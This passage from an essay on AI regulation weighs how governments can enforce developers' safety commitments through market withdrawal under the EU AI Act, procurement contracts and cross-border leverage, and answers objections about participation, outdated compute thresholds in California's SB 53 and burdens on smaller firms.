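Detaining tankers worked better than fining them because each day in port cost the owner money. The nearest equivalent for AI is to keep a model off the market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer with $20 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, being shut out of that market completely would cost it about $11 million a day, eleven times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

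This kind of leverage also works across borders. A country can set conditions for foreign developers that sell to its hospitals and banks, even though it can't make them sign a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with outsiders put similar pressure on countries to join, and banks have put pressure on countries publicly listed for weak money-laundering controls. The EU has the most leverage because its market is large. Britain or Kenya would have more leverage if they acted with other countries, since a developer might abandon one small market but would be less willing to lose ten.

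The threat is weaker for AI than for oil tankers. A port can hold a ship, but users can often reach a blocked model through a connection in another country, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Cutting off a model would also hurt the companies and public services that rely on it. The threat is more believable before a release, when few people depend on the new model. Regulators would do best to require the test results before a release and leave older models available while they decide.

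Governments can also enforce commitments through their own purchasing, often without a new law. A ministry's contract could require the developer to follow its published framework and allow the ministry to cancel if an audit finds that it hasn't. The Trump administration has already used contracts to penalize companies, though for restricting how the government uses their products. Purchasing could therefore reward or punish caution, depending on who is in office.

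### Objections to binding rules

Critics say that penalties drive participants away, which is often true of treaties because a state can refuse to join. Downs and colleagues suggested starting with a few states willing to enforce a demanding agreement. Chayes and Chayes preferred to start with easy obligations for everyone and tighten them later, as governments did to protect the ozone layer. To limit the most dangerous AI models, the small group would have to include the United States and China, and neither is likely to accept outside penalties soon. A smaller group could still set conditions for its own markets.

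The objection is much weaker for domestic law. Meta could decline the EU's code, but it has to comply with the AI Act if it wants to offer its models in the EU. Developers in California could move their offices, but they would still want to sell to Californians. The more serious threat to the state laws is the Trump administration's campaign against state regulation of AI. A developer that expects the courts or Congress to overturn a law has less reason to spend money on complying with it.

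Binding rules can also go out of date, and thresholds based on computing power are especially vulnerable. If training efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, in two years developers could match a model at SB 53's threshold today with an eighth of the computing power. The law partly addresses this by requiring a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature still has to adopt them. The EU can revise its code without amending the Act. SB 53 also missed the Hugging Face hack, but that was because legislators had defined incidents too narrowly from the start, not because the definition had gone out of date.

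Finally, critics argue that regulation favours large firms, which can afford lawyers. The American laws largely avoid this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their most demanding duties. Among the companies they cover, the burden is heavier for smaller ones. A $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.01% for one with $20 billion. A fee or fine based on revenue would be fairer. The exemption is also risky, because a start-up with few customers could train a model as dangerous as OpenAI's. Smaller frontier developers in California must still report critical incidents and publish basic information about new models, but they don't have to write a safety framework. A duty based on what a model can do would cover them, if regulators had a capability test they trusted.
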